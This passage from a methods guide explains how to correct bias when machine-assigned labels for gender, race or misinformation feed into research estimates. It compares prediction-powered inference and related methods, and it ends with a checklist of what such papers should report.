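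Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 collections of text. In one, a language model classified statements as misinformation or not with 78% accuracy. Its estimates of the share of misinformation were off by 9 percentage points on average, and the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time. With 100 hand labels, the corrected intervals contained it 96% of the time. The typical error of the corrected estimates was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand labels alone. *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis* (Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to pictures of protests, the Black Lives Matter movement and migrant caravans, and finds that even small errors by accurate systems can cause substantial bias.

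Plain prediction-powered inference can do worse than hand labels alone when the machine's labels are poor, and a rare category makes this likely. In the earlier example, 5% of people are Asian, and the service labels 90% of them correctly but also calls 8% of everyone else Asian. With 1,000 checked faces, the margin of error is 1.4 points with hand labels alone and 1.7 with the plain method. *PPI++* (2023) introduces a version that gives the machine's labels less weight when they are less informative, which cuts the margin to about 1.1 points. For a single share, the within-label method does equally well and needs only a spreadsheet.

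The choice of method for a regression depends on whether gender or race is the outcome or a predictor. The method of Egami and colleagues applies directly when gender is the outcome, as in a study of which newspapers show more women. It doesn't cover gender as a predictor, as in a study of whether women have fewer followers. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to predictors and to samples that oversample some groups. TeBlunthuis and colleagues offer an R package, misclassificationmodels, that handles both outcomes and predictors by modelling the errors explicitly. It worked in their simulations even when the errors were systematic, but it depends on the researcher describing those errors correctly.

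All these methods inherit any mistakes in the hand labels, and they need a checked sample from the collection itself.

### What to report

A paper that uses machine labels for gender or race should report:

- how the researchers drew the checked sample, how many faces it contained, and each face's chance of selection
- who annotated the faces, what question they answered, and whether they could see the service's label
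- how far the annotators agreed with one another and, separately, how often the service matched their final answer
- the confusion matrix for each group the study compares, in counts as well as percentages
- every total before and after correction, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates
- the main comparison or regression run with the machine labels alone, the hand labels alone and the two combined
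- the hand labels themselves, with the service's label and score for the same faces but without the photographs, so that others can redo the correction.
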